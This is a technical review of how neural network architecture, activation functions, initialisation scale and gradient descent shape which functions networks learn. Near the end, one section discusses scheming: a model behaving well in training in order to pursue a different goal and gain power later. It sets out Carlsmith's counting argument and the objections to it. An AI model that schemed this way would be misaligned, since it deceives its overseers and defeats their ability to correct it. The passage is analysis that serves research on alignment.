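Finzi and colleagues turn a hard constraint into a soft preference by making each layer's weight matrix a sum, W = A + B, where A must be a convolution and B can be any matrix. They give A and B Gaussian priors with variances σ_a² and σ_b². W then has variance σ_a² + σ_b² in the directions of weight space that correspond to convolutions, and only σ_b² in all other directions. Training adds a penalty of w²/(2v) for a component of size w with prior variance v. With σ_a² = 100,000 and σ_b² = 1, values they used for a different symmetry, the penalty on a component of size 1 is 0.000005 if it fits the constraint and 0.5 if it breaks it. Training therefore fits as much of the data as possible with the convolution and uses B for the rest.

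They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on four datasets that contain no images, arranging the columns of each as if they were pixels. The table gives the percentage of misclassified images for CIFAR-10 and the mean squared error for the others.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Energy | Fertility | Pendulum | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 37.6 | 0.39 | 0.049 | 4.65 | 0.66 |
| Soft preference | 12.6 | 0.73 | 0.060 | 4.25 | 0.69 |
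| Convolutional | 12.0 | 1.34 | 0.076 | 4.63 | 0.79 |

On photographs, the soft preference was almost as good as the hard constraint. On three of the other datasets, its error was between those of the hard-constrained and fully connected networks and closer to the fully connected network's, although results varied considerably between runs. Soft preferences had their clearest advantage when symmetries were approximate, as with a simulated pendulum in wind. But when predicting the movements of a simulated four-legged robot, the softly constrained network's error was about a quarter higher than an ordinary network's.

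Neyshabur gave his shallow fully connected network no information about which pixels are neighbours. He trained it with a method that pushes small weights to exactly zero, reasoning that a network with few nonzero weights has a short description. The network reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10, whereas the best fully connected network he knew of had reached 78.6%. Most of the remaining connections formed local patches. The method treats all pixels alike and works just as well if the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way, so he built in the assumption of sparse wiring, and the network learned locality from the photographs.

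Learning a symmetry from data does not always fully replace building it into the architecture. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports experiments with rotations in three dimensions. Training on rotated copies of the data brought the error of a network without built-in symmetry down to that of a network with it, but never made the first network exactly symmetric. When the copies covered only some of the rotations, scaling up neither closed the gap in error nor produced exact symmetry.

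Architectural constraints that are exact in theory may not be exact in practice. Wilson cites a 2023 finding that vision transformers, which have no convolutional constraint, can be more translation-equivariant after training than convolutional networks. Many convolutional networks shrink the image between layers, for instance by keeping every second value, so shifting the image by one pixel can change which values remain.

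### Activation functions, depth and other components

Fully connected networks have a reputation for assuming almost nothing. To test this without any training, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined networks with random weights. They drew each bias uniformly between −1 and 1, and each weight uniformly between −s and s, where

s = α√(6/(fan-in + fan-out))

With α = 1, the weights have the variance that Glorot's rule prescribes, and a larger α gives larger weights. Other distributions led to similar findings. Most of the networks had two inputs and one output, so Teney and colleagues could evaluate each one on a grid of 64 × 64 points and view the function as a greyscale picture. They measured its complexity in three ways:

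- **Frequency.** A Fourier transform writes the picture as a sum of waves. The complexity is the average frequency of the waves, weighted by their strength: Σ|f̃(k)|‖k‖ / Σ|f̃(k)|, where f̃(k) is the coefficient of the wave with frequency k.
- **Polynomial order.** This is the same average, with Chebyshev polynomials in place of waves and their order in place of frequency.
- **Compressibility.** This is a Lempel–Ziv estimate, as in the Boolean experiments. Here it is the size of the dictionary that the compressor builds from the outputs, rounded to ten levels.

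Different spectra can have the same average frequency. A wave of frequency 1 and strength 3 combined with a wave of frequency 9 and strength 1 has an average frequency of (3 + 9)/4 = 3, the same as a single wave of frequency 3. Teney and colleagues checked that the spectra of their random networks had only one peak, which makes the average a reasonable summary. The three measures also agreed closely. The table shows how each component affected them.

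| Component | Complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (relatives of ReLU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, sine and Gaussian activations | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalisation | Hardly depends on weight size any more |
| Residual connections | Very low at any depth, for every activation |
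| Multiplicative gates | Higher, even with ReLU |
| Width and size of biases | No effect |

The effect of larger weights depends on the activation function. With a sine activation, larger weights make the output change more rapidly. For inputs between −1 and 1, sin(x) goes through about a third of a cycle, while sin(20x) goes through more than six. With ReLU, larger weights mostly stretch the output.

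The other components change what reaches the activation function or what happens to its output. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the numbers in a layer to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which lets signals bypass the nonlinearity. A gate multiplies the outputs of two small sub-layers. Multiplying waves of frequencies 3 and 5 gives waves of frequencies 2 and 8, so repeated multiplication can produce high frequencies.

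Width is the clearest example of how parameter count can increase without changing a network's bias towards simple or complex functions. Doubling the width of two adjacent hidden layers quadruples the number of weights between them and lets the network fit more complicated data, but the functions computed by networks with random weights remain as simple or complex as before.

These results show that neural networks' preference for simple functions depends on particular components, which engineers kept because they worked. The early Boolean experiments with ReLU could give the impression that all neural networks have this preference. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular partly because they favour simple functions, not only because they make training more stable. That is plausible, but experiments on random networks can't show why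 these components became popular.

Teney and colleagues tested what happens without any preference by building a network with one hidden layer of sine units. Each unit has a fixed frequency, and training adjusts only the strengths and offsets of the waves. With random weights, all frequencies are equally strong and the network's output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can fit the network to its training points perfectly, but the predictions everywhere else are essentially random, like those of the learner that picks uniformly among all fitting functions.

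### From random weights to trained networks

Teney and colleagues then trained networks to predict the brightness of each pixel in a photograph of a cameraman from the pixel's coordinates. The networks were trained on 40% of the pixels and predicted the rest. Architectures that produced high frequencies with random weights also produced more of them after training. ReLU networks smoothed over fine details but could still produce sharp edges where the training pixels required them.

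Teney and colleagues next shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but not their arrangement. The ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions, so their complexity had depended on the exact arrangement. Networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations kept some of the complexity they had gained, because training had produced a few very large weights.

An earlier paper by Ramasinghe and others had argued that a complex starting function causes a complex solution. Teney and colleagues argue that the architecture causes both. When they trained ReLU networks on rapid waves and then on slower ones, the high frequencies eventually disappeared. But larger initial weights changed what trained ReLU networks learned from the photograph, even though weight size had not affected the complexity of random networks. Teney and colleagues attribute this to optimisation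 difficulties, which means the random network alone does not predict the outcome.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, use many of the same components. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, random weights and a single random token, and had it generate 100 more by always choosing the most probable next one. They repeated this 1,000 times. The sequences were fairly compressible, as Goldblum and colleagues had already observed, whereas 100 tokens picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 would usually all be different. Replacing the model's GELU activations with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex, as did a larger scaling factor in layer normalisation. The same components thus seem to have similar effects in transformers, although complexity did not always rise smoothly with the scaling factor,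 and Teney and colleagues have no explanation for that.

### Where a preference for simple functions hurts

If the preference comes from the architecture, it should hurt performance when the target is complex, and a different architecture should help. Teney and colleagues tested this on modular arithmetic. Each input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label was 1 if their sum, divided by M, left a remainder of at most M/2. As the sum increases, the label changes slowly with M = 10 but quickly with M = 4, where it runs 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and so on. ReLU networks solved the task with M = 10 but not with M = 7 or M = 4, where they fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations solved all three versions when Teney and colleagues multiplied the input to each activation function by a suitable constant. Faster-changing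 targets needed a larger constant.

Some activation functions failed however well the constant was tuned. This is evidence against the strongest version of the theory, which says that of two architectures, the one whose preferred complexity is closer to the target function's always generalises better. Two architectures can favour functions that are equally complex but have quite different shapes.

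A bias towards simple functions can also lead a network to rely on a shortcut, an easy feature that happens to match the labels. Teney and colleagues added a uniform grey strip to images of handwritten digits and made its brightness match the label in 97% of the training images. Networks biased towards simple functions relied on the strip. Networks biased towards functions of medium complexity recognised the digits best, and those biased towards very complex functions did worse.

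Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, learned the activation function itself. They represented it as straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve predictions on held-out data. The resulting function can be reused to train other networks from scratch.

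For image classification, the search hardly improved on ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it ended at a curve very like GELU, which engineers had already adopted. The gains were larger elsewhere:

- When networks had to predict the digit in an image as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, learned activations gave better results and more complex functions.
- On 16 datasets of ordinary tables, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. In a table, a small change such as the next day of the week can change the answer abruptly.
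- On modular addition, networks with learned activations reached high test accuracy about ten times faster than ReLU networks, which showed grokking.
- Over 22 arithmetic tasks, a single activation function learned on all of them reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

Another experiment paired MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs so that either half of the combined image revealed the label. ReLU networks used only the digit and did no better than chance when they had to rely on the photograph. Learned activation functions could make a network rely on either half, but with enough training it came to rely mainly on the digit again. This suggests that the activation function influences, but does not fully determine, which feature a network learns.

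The comparison favours the learned functions, because the search fits them to each task while ReLU stays fixed. The gains therefore show that ReLU is not the best choice for these tasks, but they do not show that low complexity is the only reason. On one dataset, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activations differed in accuracy at the same measured complexity.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, applied a similar search to transformers, replacing both the GELU function and the softmax, which decides how much weight each earlier token gets. The gains were large on simple algorithmic tasks. Networks learned four-digit addition two to three times faster, and results varied less between random starts. A standard transformer that had learned to copy sequences of up to 10 tokens failed completely on longer ones. An optimised design that encoded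 positions differently did better on them, though not perfectly. But a design optimised for one task rarely helped with another and often did worse than the standard transformer.

On English text and computer code, the gains were small but consistent, and they carried over between datasets. The standard transformer therefore seems close to a good compromise for language but a poor one for narrow algorithmic tasks. The models were small and each learned one task from scratch, so the results do not show what large models can do after training on varied data.

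Even within image classification, the best level of simplicity depends on the goal. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, by smoothing the activation functions in some and rescaling layer normalisation in others. Models with a stronger preference for simplicity were more accurate on images from new sources, while those with a weaker preference better withstood adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool that particular model.

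Chang and colleagues devised a new measure for these models because the one from the 2025 work on activation functions showed no consistent trend. They divide a model's sensitivity to coarse features of an image by its sensitivity to fine detail. In one model, smoother activations raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, almost entirely by lowering sensitivity to fine detail. But fine detail in an image differs from complexity in the function that labels it, a distinction Teney and colleagues made in 2024. A function can depend on fine texture and still change smoothly as the texture changes.

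That difference may help explain why simplicity improved CLIP's accuracy on new sources but caused failures in the shortcut experiments. In the paired images, the simple feature stopped working at test time. If fine detail varies more between sources of photographs than overall shape does, ignoring that detail would help accuracy on new sources.

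## Whether gradient descent or the architecture selects the solution

An engineer with unlimited time could train a network without gradient descent by drawing random weights until a network fits every training example, a procedure researchers call guess and check. If that network predicted new data as well as one trained by gradient descent, the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights would explain generalisation, and gradient descent would only be a fast way to find a fit. If it predicted worse, gradient descent would have to favour solutions that generalise better among those that fit.

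The volume hypothesis is that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume, measured as probability under the distribution of the initial weights. Whether this holds depends on the task as well as the architecture, because no network generalises from random labels. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, therefore treat the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias: if random networks tend to compute simple functions and the true function is simple, most of the networks that fit the data will generalise well.

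### What guess and check samples

Guess and check draws random networks until one fits all the training data. Let F be the probability that a random network fits, and let f be a function that fits. The first draw gives f with probability P(f), its prior probability. The second draw happens only if the first did not fit, so it adds (1 − F)P(f), the third adds (1 − F)²P(f), and so on. The sum is P(f)/F, which is what Bayes' rule gives for the prior conditioned on a perfect fit. The earlier single unit, which computed "always 1" nine times out of ten after one training example, was a case of guess and check.

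On average the procedure takes 1/F draws. If random networks match two-class labels no more often than coin flips would, matching 32 examples takes about 4 billion draws, and each further example doubles the number. Direct tests have been very small because they need so many draws.

### How much data guess and check needs

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved how many examples are enough. Let p be the probability that one random draw computes the target function exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, guess and check returns a network with a test error below ε if the number of training examples exceeds

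[−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

The target fits every training set, so guess and check stops no later than when it draws the target, which takes 1/p draws on average. Its solution therefore comes from a list of roughly 1/p functions drawn independently of the data. A function with an error of at least ε fits N independent examples with probability at most e^(−εN). The chance that any such function on the list fits is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/p, which is small once N is well above (−ln p)/ε. The remaining term in the formula covers the chance that the list is unusually long.

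Reaching an error below 5% with 95% confidence takes about 1,600 examples if p is 2^(−100) and about 14,000 if p is 2^(−1,000). The number of parameters matters only through its effect on p.

Buzaglo and colleagues then showed that p can be fairly large even for a big network. They assume that a narrow network, the teacher, produces the labels, and that every weight takes one of Q values, including zero. A wider network, the student, computes the same function if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the rest have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of the rest can take any value.

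Suppose the inputs have 100 coordinates, the teacher has 5 hidden units, the student has 100, and Q is 16. Without biases, the student has 10,100 weights, but copying the teacher fixes only 500 incoming weights and all 100 outgoing ones. So p is at least 16^(−600), and about 33,000 examples are enough for the same 5% error. A bound based on all the student's weights would require about 560,000. Each extra hidden unit adds 101 weights to the student, but copying the teacher fixes only one of them.

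The theorem explains how redundant parameters can be harmless, but it assumes that a narrow teacher exists, and nobody knows how narrow a teacher for photographs could be. It also covers only guess and check, so applying it to ordinary training requires evidence that gradient descent finds functions similar to those that guess and check finds.

### Comparing the functions themselves

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often SGD and guess and check find each function. In their main experiment, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, which allow 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible functions. They ran SGD from a million random starting points, stopping each run when the network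 fitted the training set. As a substitute for guess and check, they took a million samples from the corresponding Gaussian process.

The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method, and their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. If the Gaussian process had weighted all 2^100 labellings equally, about one sample in 10^25 would have had three errors or fewer.

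Changing the architecture also affected SGD training and the Gaussian process in the same way. Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, to a convolutional network for FashionMNIST. The average error after training fell from 2.25% to 1.96%, and the most accurate function became more probable with both methods. The researchers conclude that SGD behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler and that the main inductive bias is present before training.

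The agreement is impressive but less detailed than a comparison across 10^30 functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability depends largely on the error rates for individual images. The two methods could therefore agree this closely if both tended to misclassify the same few digits. Also, the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, and Mingard and colleagues cite work by Florian Wenzel and others that found larger differences between SGD and Bayesian sampling in finite networks.

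### Guessing with a few dozen images

In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran guess and check on finite networks. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters, and drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The tasks were two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 2 to 32 training images. The network could fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. Yet networks found by guess and check were about as accurate as those trained with SGD, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

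Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses. A network that classifies every example correctly can still lower its loss by making its outputs larger. If an output is on the correct side of the decision threshold by 1, the usual loss is 0.31, and multiplying the output by ten lowers the loss to 0.00005 without changing the predicted label. The researchers therefore rescaled all the weights to a standard size before computing the loss, then sorted the networks into bins by loss and compared accuracy within each bin. In their slides, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

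Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similarity to the initial weights. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and weights drawn between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check 82.8%. With He's initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check hardly changed. Rescaling a layer does not change the labels that a ReLU network of this kind gives, so it cannot affect guess and check. It affects SGD because large weights produce large outputs, which make the loss almost zero as soon as the network labels every training image correctly, and training practically stops.

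Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks found by guess and check, which already fitted the training images perfectly. Further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. For training sets this small, the best solutions therefore occupy only a small part of the parameter volume that fits the training images, and SGD moves towards them. But guess and check was already about 33 percentage points better than chance, so the architecture alone accounts for much of the success. SGD removed nearly four fifths of the remaining errors.

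Peleg and Hein extended the comparison to LeNet, fully connected networks and small residual networks, with at most 32 training images. Widening a network made SGD more accurate but barely changed the accuracy of guess and check or the probability of a fit. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and either worsened SGD or did not improve it. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth hurts when data are plentiful.

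Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check improves with width. Peleg and Hein attribute this to how Chiang and colleagues rescaled the loss. They divided the output by the overall size of the weights, which treats wide and narrow networks differently. Peleg and Hein instead divided it by the steepest slope, with respect to the input, that they found on the data. Within a bin of this loss, the accuracy of guess and check fell with width. The average accuracies do not depend on either rescaling and are the stronger evidence.

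### A case where gradient descent is necessary

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods mathematically in matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover an unknown matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries. In their experiments the matrix was 5 × 5 and the learner received 15 sums. The matrix had rank one, meaning every row was a multiple of a single row, so only 9 free numbers determined its 25 entries. The learner's guess was a product of matrices, W = W_d…W₂W₁, which is a deep network without activation functions if each matrix is a layer.

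With two layers, the width is the number of columns in W₂, and W is the sum of the rank-one matrices formed by multiplying each column by the matching row of W₁. When there are many random terms, the central limit theorem implies that the 25 entries of W behave like independent bell-curve variables. The 15 observed sums then give no information about the 10 unmeasured perpendicular directions. Alexander and colleagues proved that, as width grows, guess and check becomes no better in those directions than a single random draw that ignores the data. This also holds for some nonlinear activations, including tanh. By contrast, gradient descent is provably better in the two-layer linear case, because an earlier theorem guarantees that, given suitable measurements, it recovers low-rank matrices when started from small random weights.

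Depth had the opposite effect. If each of ten matrices stretched one direction by 1.5 and another by 0.5, their product would stretch the first 59,049 times as much as the second, so it would be nearly rank one. Products of many random matrices behave similarly. Alexander and colleagues proved that, with a suitable normalisation, the chance that guess and check fails to recover a rank-one matrix falls at least as fast as 1/depth. Guess and check succeeds here because the prior of a deep product happens to match the target. The same prior would be a handicap if the unknown matrix had full rank.

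The theorem about width measures error only in directions perpendicular to all the training inputs. New handwritten digits overlap heavily with the training digits, so even a Gaussian process can learn about them, and the theorem is consistent with the success of infinitely wide networks on this task. It is also consistent with the bound from Buzaglo and colleagues, which grows slowly with the student's width and eventually becomes useless. The theorem does refute any general claim that guess and check matches gradient descent. The proofs do not cover ReLU, and the depth result applies only to linear layers and rank-one targets.

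### Estimating volumes with more data

Physicists have methods for measuring volumes far too small to find by random guessing. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated each parameter as a particle moving along a line and estimated the entropy of networks with up to a million parameters. Entropy here is the logarithm of the volume of weights with a given training loss and test performance. They found that, at low training loss, the states with the most volume generally predicted better than those SGD reached, especially in narrow networks. Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the examples the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough. An earlier paper, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), also reported that the highest-entropy state had much higher test accuracy than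 a typical trained network.

These results support the volume hypothesis, whereas those of Peleg and Hein count against it. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the results differed because Yang and colleagues had used far more training data than Peleg and Hein. Pakman's group tested intermediate amounts on MNIST and FashionMNIST, with 30, 300 or 600 training images drawn from all ten classes. The three convolutional networks were a base version with 75,958 weights, a deeper one with 76,282 and a wider one with 151,862. Every weight was either −1 or 1.

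They estimated the volumes with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which groups networks by their training and test accuracy and keeps a running estimate of the number of networks in each group. At every step, the algorithm flips a few weights and always accepts the change if the new network's group has a lower estimate. If the new group's estimate is a hundred times higher, it accepts the change one time in a hundred. It then raises the estimate for the current group, which makes another visit less likely. Once it has visited all the groups about equally often, it continues with smaller adjustments until the estimates settle at the correct proportions. The longest run took 645 hours.

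The table gives the test accuracy at which the volume of perfectly fitting networks peaks, followed by the average accuracy of gradient descent on the full training set. The peaks are so sharp that guess and check would almost certainly find a network with test accuracy close to the peak.

| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
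| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| FashionMNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| FashionMNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| FashionMNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

The gap was 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and 5 to 14 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's influence grows with more data. Mingard and colleagues found almost no gap with 10,000 images, which fits this pattern.

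More data can help guess and check by ruling out large regions of bad solutions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that training on a small dataset finds the solutions that occupy the most volume for that dataset. The better solutions found with larger datasets also exist, but they occupy less volume.

This reconciles the earlier results only in part. Gradient descent was still more accurate in every comparison with 600 images, and its lead grew between 300 and 600 images in 4 of 12 cases, counting runs with small batches. Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes guess and check look better as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, guess and check made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. On FashionMNIST, the ratio fell from 1.5–1.7 to 1.2–1.6.

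The experiments differ in how they selected networks as well as in the amount of data. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low training loss, while Peleg and Hein accepted any network without training errors. If the weights cannot grow without limit, a very low loss requires every example to be well clear of the decision boundary, so part of the advantage that Yang and colleagues found may come from this stricter condition. Gradient descent works by small changes, which binary weights do not allow, so Pakman and colleagues needed a special method to train their binary networks, and its results sometimes varied widely between runs. It is not known whether the gap closes for large networks with ordinary weights.

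### What gradient descent adds

A network's margin is the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest training example. Guess and check accepts any margin above zero, but gradient descent on the usual classification loss keeps enlarging the margin after the network classifies every training example correctly. Each correctly classified example adds roughly e^(−s) to the loss, where s is how far the output exceeds the threshold. If two examples have s = 1 and s = 3, the first contributes about 7 times as much as the second. Once the weights have grown enough to multiply both values of s by five, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much. Training therefore concentrates on the examples closest to the boundary and pushes the boundary away from them.

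Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the largest margin if the data are linearly separable. Peleg and Hein found the same tendency in their networks. As width increased, margins grew strongly under SGD but only slightly under guess and check, which may explain why only SGD benefited from width.

The noise from SGD's small batches is a second possible source of bias. Pakman and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Maksym Andriushchenko and others that SGD with large steps leads to features that vary in fewer directions. Large steps can also make training unstable, and University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer "Flatter" Solutions* describes research in which such instabilities moved networks towards flatter minima. But noise cannot explain most of the advantage over guess and check. Pakman and colleagues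 found that gradient descent on the full training set, which has no batch noise, was more accurate on average than small-batch SGD in 16 of 18 comparisons.

### Counting arguments about the goals of AI systems

The same dispute affects predictions about the goals of advanced AI systems. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether a model might behave well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, which he calls scheming. He estimated about a 25% chance of scheming in a model that is goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than humans, if developers train it with standard methods on long, varied tasks.

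A counting argument gives one reason to worry that training could produce a schemer, a model that behaves well for now so that it can pursue a different goal later. Only a few specific goals would make a model behave well for the sake of what training rewards, but almost any long-term goal could give a capable model a reason to scheme. If far more schemers than honest models fit the training data, then, other things being equal, training is more likely to produce a schemer.

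Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that such arguments count functions and ignore how much of weight space each one occupies. For the Boolean network with seven inputs, counting the functions that fit 64 labels would lead us to expect predictions of the other 64 to be no better than chance, but trained networks predict simple targets well. The number of goals that fit the training data is therefore poor evidence about which goal a model will acquire.

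A defender of the counting argument can reply that the objection changes what we should count but does not settle the answer. Schemers could still occupy more volume than honest models. A long-term goal may have a short description, which would favour it under a simplicity bias. But a schemer must also work out when good behaviour serves its goal, which may take additional machinery. Nobody has measured either volume, so the objection weakens the argument for scheming but does not show that scheming is unlikely.

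Even a correct measurement of volume might mislead, because the experiments with 16 images show that gradient descent can regularly reach solutions that random draws seldom find. Mingard and colleagues found that the two methods agreed at 10,000 images, but their test images came from the same source as the training images. A schemer and an honest model could give identical answers on all such inputs and differ only in situations that never arose in training. None of these experiments compared the two methods in those situations.

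## The scale of the initial weights and what training keeps of it

Peleg and Hein compared initialisations of ReLU networks and showed that the scale of the initial weights can change which solution gradient descent finds, even where it does not affect the prior over labels.

### Two parameters for each coefficient

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out this effect exactly for a linear model. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each coefficient is a difference of squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and gradient descent adjusts u and v. Every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α, the initialisation scale, so every coefficient starts at zero and the initial function is the same for any α.

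Suppose the only training example has inputs (2, 1) and label 2. The model fits it whenever 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. Of all the solutions, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest sum of squares, while (1, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute values and ignores the second input.

The slope of the loss with respect to uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ itself, so training multiplies uᵢ by a factor instead of adding to it. The logarithm of this factor is proportional to the input xᵢ. By the time training has multiplied u₂² by E, it has multiplied u₁² by E², and it has divided v₂² and v₁² by the same amounts. The coefficients are then

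w₁ = α²(E² − 1/E²)

w₂ = α²(E − 1/E)

and training stops when 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. With α = 10, E only has to reach 1.002. For such a small change, squaring E doubles its distance from 1, so w₁ is twice w₂. With α = 0.01, E has to reach about 100, and w₁ is about 100 times w₂.

| α | w₁ | w₂ | u₁ after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 10.02 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 0.98 |
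| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 1.00 |

Woodworth and colleagues prove the general rule for gradient descent with very small steps. If it reaches an exact fit, that fit is the one with the lowest value of

Q = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α makes training minimise the sum of squares. For large z, q(z) grows only slightly faster than |z|, so a small α makes training nearly minimise the sum of absolute values, which favours solutions with many zeros.

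Reaching the sparse solution can require extremely small initial weights. If the example has inputs (1, 0.9) and label 1, the sparse solution is again (1, 0), but α = 0.01 gives (0.73, 0.30). The second coefficient falls to 0.01 only when α is about 10^(−10). Woodworth and colleagues suggest this explains why the sparse limit had been hard to demonstrate in experiments.

The scale of the initial weights matters greatly when only a few inputs are relevant. If r of d inputs affect the label, a model trained from small initial weights needs on the order of r ln d examples to predict well, while one trained from large initial weights needs on the order of d. With 5 relevant inputs out of 10,000, that is about 46 examples against 10,000, up to constant factors. Small initial weights have no such advantage if every input contributes a little, because they favour solutions with many zero weights,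 and the correct solution then has none.

### The lazy regime and the neural tangent kernel

With α = 10, training moved u₁ by only 0.2%. When the weights move so little, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x)·(θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the vector of initial weights, and ∇f lists the slope of the output with respect to each weight. This is a linear model whose features are the slopes at the start of training. Its behaviour depends on the inputs only through the kernel K(x, x′) = ∇f(θ₀, x)·∇f(θ₀, x′), which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler named the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in 2018. A network trains in the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime, if this kernel stays nearly constant during training. In the rich regime, the network's internal features change, so the kernel changes with the data.

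In the model with u and v, the kernel is 4 Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)xᵢxᵢ′, and its coefficient starts at 8α² for every input. With α = 10, the coefficients barely change during training. With α = 0.01, training multiplies the first input's coefficient by about 5,000 and the second's by about 50. The kernel then weights the first input 100 times as heavily as the second, so the model has learned which input to use.

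Early work attributed the lazy regime to great width. According to Woodworth and colleagues, Lenaic Chizat and others showed that a large scale is enough to produce it at any width. In a network with D layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by α^D and its slopes with respect to the weights by α^(D−1). Changing the output by a given amount then requires moving the weights a distance proportional to 1/α^(D−1), or 1/α^D relative to their size. Doubling the weights of a three-layer network therefore cuts their relative movement to an eighth.

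Mingard and colleagues compared tanh networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. The larger weights gave a different prior, but they may also have made training change the features less, which complicates the comparison.

The balance between layers matters as well as the overall scale. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) studies a similar linear model in which each coefficient comes from products of an incoming and an outgoing weight. The transition between regimes depends on twice the sum of the squares of the two weights. This quantity is 4 if both weights are 1 and about 200 if they are 10 and 0.1, although their product is 1 in both cases. Unbalanced initial weights can therefore make training lazy even when their product is very small. In the paper's experiments, the models with balanced weights predicted best on the sparse problem.

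Infinitely wide networks with the usual initialisation are lazy too, but gradient descent on them does not give the same predictions as the Gaussian process described earlier. That process corresponds to training only the last layer, whereas training every layer adds a term to the kernel from the slopes with respect to the earlier weights. For the ReLU network with one hidden layer, the Gaussian process predicted 0.32 at (0, 1) after an observation of 1 at (1, 0). With the NTK, the average prediction over random starts is 0.16, because the earlier layer doubles the kernel between an input and itself but adds nothing between perpendicular inputs.

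### What remains of the initial function

A lazy network never fully loses the random function it started with. If X stands for the training inputs, y for their labels and f₀ for the initial function, training with squared loss ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

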